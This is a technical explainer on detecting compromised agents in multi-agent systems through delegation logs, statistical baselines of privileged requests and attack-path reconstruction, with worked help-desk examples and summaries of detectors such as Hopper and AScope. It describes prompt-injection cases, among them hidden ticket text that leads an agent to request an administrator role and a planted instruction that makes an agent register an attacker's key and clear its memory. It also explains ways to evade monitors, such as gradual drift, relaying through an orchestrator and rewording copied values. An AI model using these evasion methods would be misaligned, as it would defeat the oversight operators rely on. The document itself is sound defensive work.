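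When a request passes from one program to another, the trace identifier has to travel with it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has a standard place for it. Model Context Protocol (2026) added this convention to the official documentation in July, although some software already followed it. For requests between agents, A2A recommends, but doesn't require, sending the identifiers in the headers of each web request and logging the task and session.

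Version 1.0 of A2A also lets a message refer to earlier tasks. In an example from the software company MuleSoft, the receiving agent then gets the conversations from those tasks as context. Hostile text from a conversation that ended long before could reach the agent this way, so the delegation graph needs an edge for each reference.

Operating-system logs show which files a program opened and which connections it made, regardless of what the agent's own software reports. AgentSight, a tool described by Wang and colleagues, works from outside the application to monitor both an agent's exchanges with its language model and its effects on the system. Such tools may miss the delegation itself, however. For example, AutoGen's agents can exchange messages within a single program, and Ben Naim notes that those messages are invisible to the operating system. Even when an outside tool captures an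 action, someone still has to connect it to the agent and request responsible. AScope is designed to help with this by joining agent logs with system logs.

### Edges that are missing from the record

Shared memory creates one of these gaps. In the constructed example, when the Accounts agent acts on a note from Intake, there is no request to log. Ben Naim recommends recording which agents normally write to and read from each store, then looking for an unusual note followed by unusual behaviour from the agent that read it. Investigators can trace a particular attack only if the log also identifies the note. Otherwise, they would know only that Accounts read something from a store that Intake had used.

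Agents that belong to other organisations are harder to monitor. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A treats the agent receiving a task as opaque, so the organisation that sends the task can't inspect that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The receiving agent may also pass on part of the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers a chain in which agent A delegates to B and B to C. A may have no agreement with C and no means of monitoring it. The paper proposes that A monitor how well B supervises C, and that a trusted third party certify B's methods. A's operator would still have no record of what C did.

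If several agents share an account, the receiving system's log shows the account but not which agent used it. GitHub's records likewise showed Google's triage agent as a trusted collaborator. Each agent therefore needs its own identifier, separate from the credential it uses. Under the Kubernetes proposal, every request would carry an agent identifier and a user identifier. A compromised agent that can write its own request headers could falsify both, which is one reason to use signed delegation tokens.

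Comparing the sender's and receiver's logs could expose an attacker who impersonates Intake with a stolen credential. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that when one organisation controls all the agents, each internal message appears twice in the combined log, once as sent and once as received. If Accounts has a record of receiving a request from Intake, but Intake's software has no record of sending it, someone else may be using the credential, or the logging software may have lost an event.

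A program can also fail to connect a request to its trace if the sender adds an unexpected prefix to a field name. Model Context Protocol (MCP) developers standardised the field names to prevent this. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a client that loses its connection during a response has to resend the request with a new request identifier, so a log organised by those identifiers would show two requests where the agent intended one. The Kubernetes proposal recommends keeping the same trace identifier for every attempt.

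Some operators save money by storing only a sample of their traces, which can leave privileged requests out of the record. They can avoid this by always keeping those requests. When a request's parent is missing, the request looks like the start of a new task, and an investigator can't trace it back to the ticket that caused it. An operator could raise an alert whenever a privileged request has no parent, but if some components still fail to pass on their identifiers, faulty software will cause many of those alerts.

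## Building a baseline of privileged requests

An operator can use a log of delegation events to count how often each agent asks another for each kind of action. A baseline built from those counts lets a monitor flag requests that are unlikely given past behaviour. To build one, the operator sorts actions by privilege, chooses which requests to compare with each other, collects a period of clean data and estimates how often each action occurs. The monitor can then score new requests, while the operator sets the alert threshold and keeps the baseline up to date.

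Researchers have done little work on building these baselines for agents. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of published defences, found none that directly addressed anomaly detection while agents are running. The closest work monitored how agents use tools. Most of the relevant statistical methods come from research on computer networks, where researchers have scored connections between machines in a similar way.

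### Sorting actions into privilege levels

A privilege level is a rating of how much harm an action could do. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool low, medium or high. The rating depends on whether the tool can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

The ratings should follow the permissions an agent holds, which may be broader than its job suggests. In one of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, an agent that installs software updates can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. An operator who had rated everything this agent does as routine maintenance would have rated deleting security logs the same as applying the patch. It is safer to rate each combination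 of action and resource, and to revise the ratings whenever permissions change.

Reversibility also needs some care. Reading a record changes nothing in the database, but nobody can undo a disclosure, so the level should rise with the amount of data. The constructed help desk could use these levels:

| Level | Weight | Actions in the constructed help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | Read one customer's record; look up a user account |
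| Medium | 2 | Read several records; reset a password |
| High | 3 | Update a record; export records; grant an ordinary role; grant the administrator role |

Updating a record is in the top level because it can redirect a customer's password reset link. The weights are a judgement about relative harm, and the monitor will use them to adjust its scores.

The most serious actions are probably a small share of the total. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the share at a help desk could be very different. If it is similarly small, staff can examine high-level requests much more closely than the rest.

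Anthropic had to judge each call in isolation and could not reconstruct how several calls combined. Privilege levels have the same weakness, because an agent can copy a customer database by reading one record at a time, and each of those requests is rated low.

### What to measure on each edge

In April 2026 Ben Naim proposed that operators give each edge of the delegation graph its own baseline, in addition to the baselines for individual agents. It would cover four properties:

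- **Payload:** which fields a request normally contains. A request from Intake to Records might always have a customer number and never an email address to send the result to.
- **Scope:** how much the request covers, such as one customer or a whole region.
- **Frequency:** how often the sender makes such requests.
- **Downstream effect:** what the receiver normally does next, such as reading one record and replying.

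This would catch both odd requests in his invented attack on a financial company. But his employer, ARMO, sells monitoring software, and the proposal comes with no detection or false alarm rates. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives similar advice. It recommends learning the normal mix of tools, their rates and their arguments separately for each deployment. (An argument here is a value that an agent supplies to a tool, such as a date or a name.)

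*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides some evidence about which of these properties are stable enough to use. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each ran the same 19 tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same call. Two runs of a task usually used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical sequences. The tool arguments matched less well, with an average of 0.69, and fewer than 5% of the final written answers were identical.

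The differences in arguments were mostly harmless, such as a different date format or search phrase, and did not predict whether the agent completed the task correctly. A baseline of exact payloads would therefore flag many ordinary requests. A better baseline counts types of action and keeps only the arguments that matter for security, sorted into broad categories. For example, the help desk could distinguish "one record" from "several records" and ignore how Intake words the request. However, Yagubyan tested single agents, and agents that write to each other in free text may vary more.

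### Choosing the context and the clean period

The monitor has to compare each request with similar ones. The simplest way to group requests is by edge, the pair of sender and receiver, so requests from Intake to Records form one group and requests from the orchestrator to Records form another. An operator could also separate requests by time of day or by whether an employee or a stranger started the task.

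*Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2022) modelled how many different machines each of 7,504 employees logged in to per hour. The models were trained on 20 days of data and used to flag unusually high counts in the next seven. A single model for all users and hours flagged 1.10% of the observations. This fell to 0.70% when the model also took account of the hour and the day of the week.

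Adding context also leaves less data for each comparison. Suppose the constructed help desk has 10,000 requests from Intake to Records. Splitting them by hour of the day and two types of requester produces 48 groups, with an average of about 208 requests each. A new action is much weaker evidence of an attack if it was absent from 208 earlier requests than if it was absent from 10,000.

The operator then collects data from a period when no agent was known to be compromised. The period should be long enough to include the normal cycles of the business. Three weeks could miss the end of the month, when the accounts department asks for exports that nobody needs at other times.

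### Scoring a request

With these counts, the monitor can estimate the probability of each action on an edge:

P(a|e) = (n + α) / (N + αK)

Here n is the number of times action a occurred on edge e, N is the total number of requests on that edge, and K is the number of possible action types. The small constant α keeps the probability of an action that has never occurred above zero. With α = 0.5, the formula adds 0.5 to the count of each action type.

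The surprise of a request is −log2 P, measured in bits. A surprise of 1 bit means a probability of one half, and each further bit halves the probability. Rare requests therefore get high scores and common ones get scores near zero.

In the constructed help desk, 9,960 of Intake's 10,000 requests to Records asked for one record and 40 asked for several. None asked Records to update or export anything. There are four action types, so the denominator is 10,000 + 0.5 × 4 = 10,002. Multiplying each surprise by the weight for its privilege level gives the final score:

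| Constructed request from Intake to Records | Count | Probability | Surprise (bits) | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one record | 9,960 | 0.9958 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Read several records | 40 | 0.0040 | 7.9 | 2 | 15.9 |
| Update a record | 0 | 0.00005 | 14.3 | 3 | 42.9 |
| Export records | 0 | 0.00005 | 14.3 | 3 | 42.9 |

The score for an export depends partly on the choice of α. With α = 1 its surprise would be 13.3 bits, and with α = 0.01 it would be 19.9. The surprise of reading several records would barely change, because that estimate rests on 40 real cases. An operator should therefore choose α before looking at the alerts and not change it afterwards.

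The formula also doesn't account for volume. If Intake asked for 2,400 single records in an hour, each request would still score 0.006. Catching this requires a separate model of how many requests per hour are normal, like the one Hawryluk and colleagues built for logins.

### A request on an edge that no agent has used

Now suppose Intake never wrote to Accounts during the clean period, because the orchestrator handled all the password resets. Then the hidden text in a ticket leads Intake to ask Accounts for an administrator role. Accounts also has four action types: look up an account, reset a password, grant an ordinary role and grant the administrator role. This edge has no past requests, so the probability is 0.5 / (0 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.25, and the surprise is only 2 bits.

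This is much too low for the most dangerous request in the example. With no data, the formula makes all four actions equally likely, whatever the value of α. It gives the probability of each action when Intake writes to Accounts, but leaves out how unusual it is for Intake to write to Accounts at all.

Adding the surprise of the receiver given the sender fixes this. Intake can write to three other agents, and all 10,000 of its past requests went to Records. (Its reports to the orchestrator are replies and don't count.) The probability that its next request goes to Accounts is 0.5 / (10,000 + 0.5 × 3), or about 1 in 20,000, which is 14.3 bits. Adding the 2 bits for the action gives 16.3 bits, and multiplying by 3, the weight for a high-level action, gives a score of 48.9. Scores for Intake's requests to Records hardly change, because it almost always writes there.

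This method has a precedent in network security. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (Perusquía, Griffin and Villa, 2020) describes how Turcotte and colleagues looked for stolen login credentials. For each credential, they multiplied the probability of the computer making a connection, the probability of the server given that computer, and the probability of the type of event given both. Multiplying these probabilities is equivalent to adding surprises. Their estimates also combined counts with a small prior allowance for events that had not yet occurred.

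A new edge is a less reliable sign of compromise in networks where new edges appear often. *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (2020) used 56 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory to predict the activity that followed. In the test period, 15% of the links between users and machines (11,418 of 76,240) had not occurred in the first 56 days. A help desk with four agents has only 12 possible edges, so the legitimate ones should all appear quickly. A large system in which agents discover each other automatically may keep producing new edges, as the laboratory's network did.

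The receiver's history can help separate the two cases. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) notes that a new connection is of special interest when the receiving computer otherwise gets few new connections. By this reasoning, an agent's first request to Accounts, which has previously received requests only from the orchestrator, matters more than its first request to a directory that every agent eventually consults.

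The absence of an expected request can also be suspicious. *Anomaly Detection in Large Scale Networks with Latent Space Models* (2019) flags pairs of computers that did not communicate when its model predicted they would. If Accounts normally asked Records to confirm a customer's identity before granting a role, a grant without that check would be worth investigating.

Tests on computer networks suggest that monitoring only for surprising behavior will miss some attacks. Perusquía and colleagues report results from another Los Alamos dataset, in which security staff simulated an intrusion from four computers. Two models ranked all the computers by how surprising their connections were. The better model ranked the four at 1, 74, 2,754 and 6,984, so an analyst working down the list would probably have found two of them and never reached the others. The models used only data on which computers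 connected to each other, not what each connection was for. Information about privilege levels might have helped, but nobody has run the equivalent test on agents.

### Setting the threshold and updating the baseline

The operator can choose a threshold by scoring past requests and counting the alerts each candidate would raise. In the constructed example, a threshold of 15 would raise 40 alerts over the clean period, one for each request to read several records. A threshold of 20 would raise none on this edge and would still catch an export or Intake's request for a role. Data from after the clean period gives a better test, because the baseline will fit the data that produced it. The right threshold also depends on how many alerts the staff can investigate.

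A high threshold may miss nearly all subtle attacks, and lowering it does not fully solve the problem. For *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) created 75 scenarios of people and programs logging in to a computer, 20 of which were malicious but only slightly unusual. OpenSearch, which detects statistical departures from past behaviour, caught three of the 20. Wazuh, which applies fixed rules, caught four. A small language model that read a description of each scenario caught 16. The sample is tiny, but it shows how much an attack can differ from normal behaviour without producing a large statistical change.

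Finally, the baseline needs new data as the business changes. The operator can add each week's requests to the counts and gradually discard old ones. Requests that raised an alert should stay out until someone confirms that they were legitimate, or the monitor will learn to treat attacks as normal.

### New agents

A new agent has no history, which security analysts call the cold start problem. Suppose the company adds a second intake agent for tickets in Spanish. This agent can write to four other agents. If its first request is for an administrator role, the surprise is 2 bits for the receiver and 2 for the action, which gives a weighted score of 12, below the threshold of 20. The same request from the original Intake scored 48.9. The newest agent's requests are therefore the least likely to raise an alert, even though the company knows least about that agent.

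The operator can reduce this problem by pooling similar agents. For example, the monitor could treat the Spanish agent as if it had already made 100 requests in the same proportions as the original Intake. If its first request were again for an administrator role, the surprise would be 7.7 bits for the receiver and 2 for the action. The weighted score would be 29, which is above the threshold but well below the original Intake's 48.9. As the Spanish agent makes more requests of its own, they gradually outweigh the borrowed ones.

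Hawryluk and colleagues found that pooling similar users and considering the type of login as well as the time also reduced the share of observations flagged, from 0.70% to 0.57%. Groups based on behaviour did slightly better than groups based on the company's divisions, where people with the same job title may use quite different machines.

Nobody knows whether the missing alerts were false alarms, because the data did not record any attacks. The study also left out users with fewer than ten observations in the training period, so it did not test the newest accounts. Pooling an agent with a badly chosen group can hide an attack. For example, if the operator pooled the Spanish agent with the orchestrator, which regularly writes to Accounts, the request for a role would look normal. Until a new agent has enough history, the company could require a person to approve its high-level requests,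 but this would slow down work.

### Rare but legitimate administration

Some legitimate actions are as rare as attacks. Once a year, an auditor might ask the hypothetical company for a full export of its billing records. The export would get a high score every time, and collecting more data would not help much.

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied the related problem of finding AI agents that employees had installed without permission. For each kind of agent, they built a "behavioural twin" that ran the same program but connected it to a non-AI service. Two rules that considered only behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checked the identity of the remote service, flagged none of the twins, and in most runs it found every agent. They tested only 12 artificial agents on one workstation, but whenever two events produce the same behaviour, a monitor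 needs other evidence to distinguish them.

For a rare export, that evidence could be an approval that a named employee recorded outside the agents' conversation. The monitor would still score the export as unusual, but it would close the alert if the approval matched the requester, the data and the date. Employees would have to record approvals reliably, and the agents must not be able to write to the list of approvals. Marking exports as normal would take less work, but an attacker could then make the same request without raising an alert.

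### Variable orchestrators

An orchestrator that chooses agents afresh for each task produces more varied requests than a fixed pipeline. Vague tasks increase the variation further. In Yagubyan's tests, the similarity of tool sequences fell from 0.89 for well-specified tasks to 0.79 for ambiguous ones, and the match between arguments fell from 0.72 to 0.52.

Ben Naim recommends ranges instead of exact sequences for such systems. The baseline might record how many rounds of messages a task normally takes and how often one agent follows another. If a planning agent usually finishes in four to seven rounds, a run of forty would raise an alert, but a run of eight might not.

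The estimate for new receivers can also adapt to the sender. Perusquía and colleagues describe a model, based on the Pitman–Yor process, in which the probability of a new event increases with the number of different events already observed. An orchestrator that has contacted 30 different agents would get a lower surprise score for contacting another than Intake would for its first request outside Records.

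These allowances make it easier for an attacker to hide, because a compromised orchestrator can do more while staying within a wide range than while following a fixed sequence. Even a narrow baseline will not catch Intake if Intake gets the orchestrator to relay its request over an edge the orchestrator normally uses. Where possible, the operator can reduce the variation by giving agents clearer tasks, although this makes the system somewhat less flexible.

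### Changes of model or prompt

Replacing the model can suddenly change an agent's behavior. In Yagubyan's tests, the average similarity between runs was 0.92 for GPT-4.1 mini but 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B, which used about twice as many different tool sequences per task. A new prompt could have a similar effect. For example, if Intake were now prompted to check a customer's earlier invoices before replying, requests to read several records would become common without any attack.

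The operator should retrain the baseline after each release. Recording the model and prompt version with every event lets the operator separate the old behaviour from the new. The operator can also run the new version on recorded tasks before releasing it, using copies of the real tools, and compare its requests with those of the old version.

Each retraining takes computing time and leaves a period in which the baseline is weak. It also gives an attacker an opportunity, because staff may assume that strange requests after a release come from the new model. Retraining only the affected edges limits these problems. If Intake gets a new prompt, for example, the monitor can keep its baseline for the orchestrator's requests to Accounts.

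### A contaminated training period

*Anomaly Detection in Large Scale Networks with Latent Space Models* states the usual assumption that all past activity was free of anomalies. If an attacker was already active during the supposedly clean period, the baseline will treat part of the attack as normal. Suppose 100 of Intake's 10,000 requests to Records had been malicious exports. Another malicious export would have a surprise of 6.6 bits instead of 14.3, and its weighted score would be 19.9, just below the threshold of 20.

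Attacks on agents may be especially hard to exclude from the training data, because hostile text can sit in an agent's memory for weeks before it has any effect. Chu found that no benchmark in the literature up to April 2026 tested attacks that build up over several sessions. It is therefore unclear how well detectors handle them.

The most direct remedy is to have someone check every high-level request in the clean period before it is counted. This is practical if such requests are rare, but it leaves low-level requests unchecked. The company could also generate training data in an isolated test system where no stranger can submit a ticket. That data would be cleaner but less realistic, so ordinary customers' requests would cause more false alarms. Perusquía and colleagues mention statistical methods designed to tolerate some contamination, though in 2020 they found that researchers had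 explored few Bayesian versions of these methods for security.

### Gradual change

Normal behaviour also changes slowly as the company gains customers or offers new services, so a fixed baseline will cause more and more false alarms. But if the baseline updates automatically, an attacker can get malicious requests treated as normal by starting with a few extra requests and adding more each week, so that each week's requests differ little from those of the week before.

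Keeping the original baseline alongside the current one makes this harder. The monitor can score each request against recent behaviour and compare each month's totals with those of the clean period. If Intake asked for several records 40 times in its first 10,000 requests and 400 times in its latest 10,000, someone should find out why, even if the increase took a year. However, staff will also have to explain every legitimate trend.

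Change-point methods can detect smaller shifts by accumulating evidence over many observations. Perusquía and colleagues describe a test in which researchers took a recorded attack that flooded a network with traffic and weakened it until it raised the average rate by about 2%, from 13,330 to 13,600 packets per unit of time. The method detected the weakened attack 22 seconds after it began, but also raised two false alarms. A help desk has far fewer events than a network, so the method would take much longer to detect a change of that size there.

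None of these comparisons shows why an agent's requests changed. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests using the agent's goal to distinguish legitimate adaptation from suspicious shifts. For instance, if the company had just begun to handle billing disputes, more requests for old invoices would make sense, but more requests for administrator roles would not. This requires a reliable record of the goal that a compromised agent cannot edit.

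### Fixed rules for the gravest actions

For a few actions, the operator may prefer a rule that applies regardless of how often they occur. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a rule that raises an alert if any agent working on a delegated task, however far down the chain of delegation, reads, shares, exports or uploads a resource labelled as highly sensitive. An attacker therefore can't avoid the alert by having one agent create another to perform the action.

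Such a rule works on the first day, and a contaminated or outdated baseline can't weaken it. In the constructed help desk, the operator might require an alert for every grant of the administrator role. Suppose the orchestrator sent Accounts 1,000 requests in the clean period and 20 of them were for that role. Under the formula, another such request has a surprise of 5.6 bits and a weighted score of 16.8, so it would not reach the threshold, but the fixed rule would catch it.

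The rule would also have raised 20 alerts for legitimate grants in the clean period, and someone would have had to check each one. It also depends on accurate labels, since it would miss an export of an unlabelled table. Fixed rules are therefore practical only for actions that are rare and serious, and they cover only the dangers someone thought of in advance.

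## Linking requests into an attack path

In the hypothetical help desk, a baseline for each edge would catch a compromised Intake agent that asked Accounts for an administrator role. It could miss the same request if the orchestrator relayed it, because the orchestrator regularly writes to Accounts.

### Where a request began

Suppose the orchestrator sent Accounts 600 requests during the clean period, and 12 of them were for the administrator role. With four action types, the edge formula gives another such request a probability of 12.5 / 602, or 5.6 bits of surprise. The weighted score is 16.8, below the threshold of 20.

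The monitor can do better by also considering where each request began, which it finds by following the parent fields back to the first event in the chain. In this constructed log, 400 of the requests began with a ticket from outside the company, and none of those were for the administrator role. Employees began the other 200, including all 12 grants.

| Constructed requests from the orchestrator to Accounts | Number | Administrator grants | Surprise of another grant (bits) | Weighted score |
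|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 12 | 5.6 | 16.8 |
| Began with an outside ticket | 400 | 0 | 9.7 | 29.0 |
| Began with an employee | 200 | 12 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

The malicious grant now raises an alert, while a grant that an employee asked for scores lower than before. The method works only if the log contains enough requests of each origin. If fewer than 49 requests had begun with tickets, a grant that began with one would stay below the threshold even if no ticket had led to a grant before. The method also works badly if tickets often lead to legitimate grants. With 8 grants among the 400, the surprise would fall back to 5.6 bits.

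*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how a request's origin can get lost. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user gave the orchestrator permission only to read. The payment service can confirm which program is calling, but it has no way to detect that a stranger's email started the chain.

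*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) tested a related use of origin on single agents. Its monitor records where each value in a tool call came from, such as the user's request or an email. A classifier learns from labelled runs which combinations of action and source are harmless, and a language model judges the few unclear cases. Across 5,380 recorded runs by seven agents, the system blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. It did worse on the GitHub and shopping agents, whose legitimate tasks often use values from text that strangers wrote.

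The agent itself reports the sources, so a compromised agent could lie about them. One check looks for values copied word for word from untrusted text, but an agent could get past it by rewording them.

### How Hopper finds the original user

Network defenders face a similar question when an attacker uses stolen credentials. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) studied 15 months of logins between computers at Dropbox. Alerting on every login on an edge with no recent history would have produced more than 1,600 alerts a month. Many employees had innocent reasons for such logins, such as covering for a colleague or returning from a long holiday.

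The detector Hopper looks for a path of logins in which a user switches to someone else's credentials and reaches a machine that they could not access with their own.

Suppose an attacker who controls Alice's laptop logs in to a server as Alice, steals credentials that Bob left there, and uses them to log in to a second server. The record of the second login contains only Bob's name. To trace the path back, Hopper treats every login to the first server in the preceding 24 hours as a possible cause, because Dropbox requires a fresh login after that time. If Alice's is the only one, the path must include a switch from her credentials to Bob's. Hopper then identifies Alice as the "causal user", the person whose machine started the path, and raises an alert if the path includes a machine she had not used in the past 30 days.

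If Bob had also logged in to the first server that day, either user could have made the second login. In these ambiguous cases, Hopper scores how rare the path is. It counts the days on which each of three things had occurred: the rarest login before the switch, the rarest login from the switch onwards, and any path connecting the first machine to the last. It then ranks the path against those of the past month. The operator sets a daily limit on these alerts based on how many staff can handle. In the main test, the limit was five.

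Dropbox's security staff staged one attack, and Ho and colleagues simulated 326 more. Hopper detected 309 of the 327, or 94.5%, with about nine false alarms a day. The best earlier detector, which looked for rare logins, produced nearly eight times as many false alarms when set to catch the same number of attacks. In one simulated attack, every login followed an edge that legitimate users had used before. Hopper caught it because the attacker switched credentials, but the earlier detector would have had to raise over 14,000 alerts in 13 months to catch it.

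Hopper missed 18 attacks. It missed nine because the log had wrong details about a machine, such as its owner. The other nine attacks followed edges that legitimate users had used on at least three earlier days. In ambiguous cases, wrongly inferred paths contributed to about half the false alarms, often on gateway machines that several administrators had recently used.

### From logins to delegations

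An orchestrator resembles one of those gateways. If 30 tickets were open when the orchestrator in the constructed example wrote to Accounts, a monitor that relied on timing would have 30 possible origins for the request, and a reliable parent field would narrow them to one. A good delegation log should therefore suit this method better than login records do.

Hopper's two properties also closely match those of a confused deputy, which *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines as a deputy that, because of a request, uses a privilege the requester lacks. In the constructed attack, the causal user is the ticket's author, who could not have granted the role. Accounts supplies the new credentials.

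Hopper's rule would still fail if an operator applied it unchanged to agents. Ho and colleagues expect employees to log in under their own names, so a switch of credentials is suspicious, but agents that divide privileges between them switch credentials constantly. When a locked-out customer asks for a password reset, Accounts uses a permission that the customer lacks, so even this routine request matches the rule. To avoid an alert for every reset, the monitor has to use both the path and a baseline of the actions each origin normally leads to.

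### How AScope builds and scores a path

*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, which is designed to reconstruct paths through systems of agents. It joins the agents' own logs with events from the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) explains that both are needed because agent logs omit actions outside the agent's own program, and kernel logs don't show what an action was for.

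Wei, Shen and colleagues illustrate this in *Poster* with MAScope, an earlier version of the system. In their example, a web agent downloads a configuration document, a code agent uses it to update a script, and a third agent runs the script. The steps look routine, but the kernel log shows the script reading a private login key and sending it to an outside address. Joining the logs connects the stolen key to the document that started the attack.

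AScope matches the two logs by time and gives each agent, program, file and address a consistent name. It turns every log entry into an edge with a subject, an object, a type of action and a time. A language model then extracts sensitive items from the text, using a two-level list of categories. Each item gets a sensitivity score, with a base of 0.96 for passwords and 0.68 for contact details. Clues such as an outside destination can raise the score.

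The risk score of an event is:

w = (sum of item scores) × (weight of the action type) × (1 + β, if the destination is untrusted)

Here β is an extra penalty for untrusted destinations, and the last factor is 1 for trusted ones. The action weights are 0.31 for messages between agents, 0.57 for starting or ending a program, 0.79 for reading or writing a file, and 0.78 for network traffic. Cai and colleagues set each weight by averaging their risk ratings for about 110 to 120 sample records of that type.

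AScope then adds up the events on a path:

path score = Σ γ^(T − t) × w

In this formula, t is the time of an event, T is the time of the last event on the path, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of older events. If γ were 0.9 per minute, an event ten minutes before the end would count for 35% of its full score, and an event an hour before would count for 0.2%. The paths with the highest scores go to a supervisor, another language model that decides whether they are attacks.

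These weights suit data theft better than the constructed role grant. Suppose two messages between agents, a minute apart, contain a customer's contact details. A minute later, Accounts either writes the customer's new role to a file or emails the customer a temporary password. With γ at 0.9 per minute, trusted destinations and no extra clues, the path ending in the role grant scores 0.90 and the path ending in the password email scores 1.11. The ordinary password reset would therefore rank above the attack, because granting a role doesn't expose a secret. If the model extracts no sensitive item from an event, the event scores zero regardless of its effect.

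### What the supervisor checks

The supervisor first checks intent by comparing the path with a list of permitted goals, resources and limits. AScope derives this list from the user's first request and the agents' declared plan, which makes sense for an assistant that works for a trusted employee. At the constructed help desk, however, the first request is the ticket, so an attacker who openly asked for the administrator role would influence what the list permits. AScope also accepts a policy written in advance, and a help desk that serves the public would need one.

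To check data flow, the supervisor looks for a path that contains both an item with a sensitivity of at least 0.7 and an untrusted destination. Raising the minimum to 0.8 cut recall from 100% to 42% on a separate set of validation records, because the check then excluded moderately sensitive items.

In the last check, which best fits the role grant, a language model estimates each node's privilege level and the supervisor looks for unauthorised moves from a lower level to a higher one. Legitimate privileged requests also move upwards, so the result depends on which moves the model classifies as authorised. For each alert, the supervisor gives a short reason that cites evidence such as a tool, file or command.

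### AScope's results on ten attacks

According to *ChainWatch* (2026), no existing benchmark includes labelled sessions in which harmless-looking calls build towards an attack. Cai and colleagues built their own, with ten attack scenarios across five applications and about 2,000 log entries per scenario. They marked the malicious nodes and paths by hand.

| What AScope had to find | Marked | Found | False detections | Precision | Recall | F1 |
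|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 72 | 55 | 2 | 96.5% | 76.4% | 85.3% |
| Complete paths | 23 | 13 | 3 | 81.3% | 56.5% | 66.7% |

AScope found at least one path in every scenario, so an analyst would have had a starting point for an investigation. It sometimes merged paths that met at the same node, which lowered the number of exact matches. All ten scenarios contained an attack, so they don't measure how many alerts AScope would raise during normal operation.

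In one scenario, which resembles the relay at the constructed help desk, a fake agent joins the system and gives malicious instructions to the planning agent, which then has a second agent read a staff database and a third email the data to the attacker. AScope found the complete path and all five malicious nodes. But it began its trace when an agent sent sensitive data to an unknown address, and an attacker who wants an administrator role doesn't need to send any data out.

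The graph accounts for most of AScope's performance. When the same supervisor model read the raw logs without the graph, the F1 score for nodes fell from 85.3% to 21.9%. Leaving out sensitive-item extraction reduced the score to 62.0%, and leaving out path analysis reduced it to 78.3%.

Cai and colleagues also compared AScope with two other detectors on the same nodes. Qwen3Guard, a model that screens text for unsafe content, scored 35.8%. G-Safeguard, which uses a graph neural network to find compromised agents from their conversations, scored 9.5%. The comparison disadvantages G-Safeguard because the full graph also contains files, programs and network addresses, which don't take part in conversations.

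Extraction was much less accurate for attacks that abuse identity and privilege, which matter most when monitoring privileged requests. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the F1 score for extracting sensitive items was 25.0% for these attacks, compared with 62.2% overall. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 16.7%, compared with 60.6% overall. This may be partly because the category list covers passwords, keys, personal details, code and payment data, but not roles or permissions. An operator who wanted to catch role grants could add a category for them and give it a high score, though nobody has tested this.

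Analysing one scenario took between 52 and 197 seconds, depending on the language model. Building the graph took less than 20 milliseconds, and extraction took most of the rest. An attacker with a new administrator role could do a lot in that time, so AScope is better suited to investigating requests than to approving them as they happen.

### When only application logs are available

Cai and colleagues also tested AScope on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an attacker tries to hijack an agent through text returned by a tool. AgentDojo's records contain no kernel events. They compared AScope with AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck as an experimental auditor of an agent's reasoning. Both detectors received the same application logs and used GPT-5.6 Sol.

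| Result on 645 AgentDojo traces | AScope | AlignmentCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks detected | 284 of 288 (98.6%) | 284 of 288 (98.6%) |
| Other traces flagged | 81 of 357 (22.7%) | 35 of 357 (9.8%) |
| Precision | 77.8% | 89.0% |

AScope and AlignmentCheck disagreed on 46 traces. In all of them the attack failed, and only AScope flagged the trace. The difference was largest on tasks that used the workplace chat service Slack, where AScope flagged 18 of 29 traces of failed attacks and AlignmentCheck flagged two. Because these traces came from runs under attack, AScope's false positives were often failed injections flagged as successful ones. The 22.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often AScope would flag ordinary work. Some operators would also want to know about failed attempts.

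When AScope had only application logs, it caught no more attacks than a simpler auditor and raised more than twice as many false alarms. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the missing kernel evidence, which could show whether an injected instruction had any effect. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running the ten scenarios without kernel events. Their test without a graph still used the raw logs, so it measured the value of linking events rather than that of kernel data.

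Application logs can also be enough to reconstruct an attack that someone has already noticed. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent copying a software release to GitHub. Hidden text on the release page makes the agent register the attacker's login key and later clear its memory. Those two actions share no data, and legitimate steps come between them. AgentTracer uses the agent's recorded reasoning to connect them, then compares each action with what the user's request would allow.

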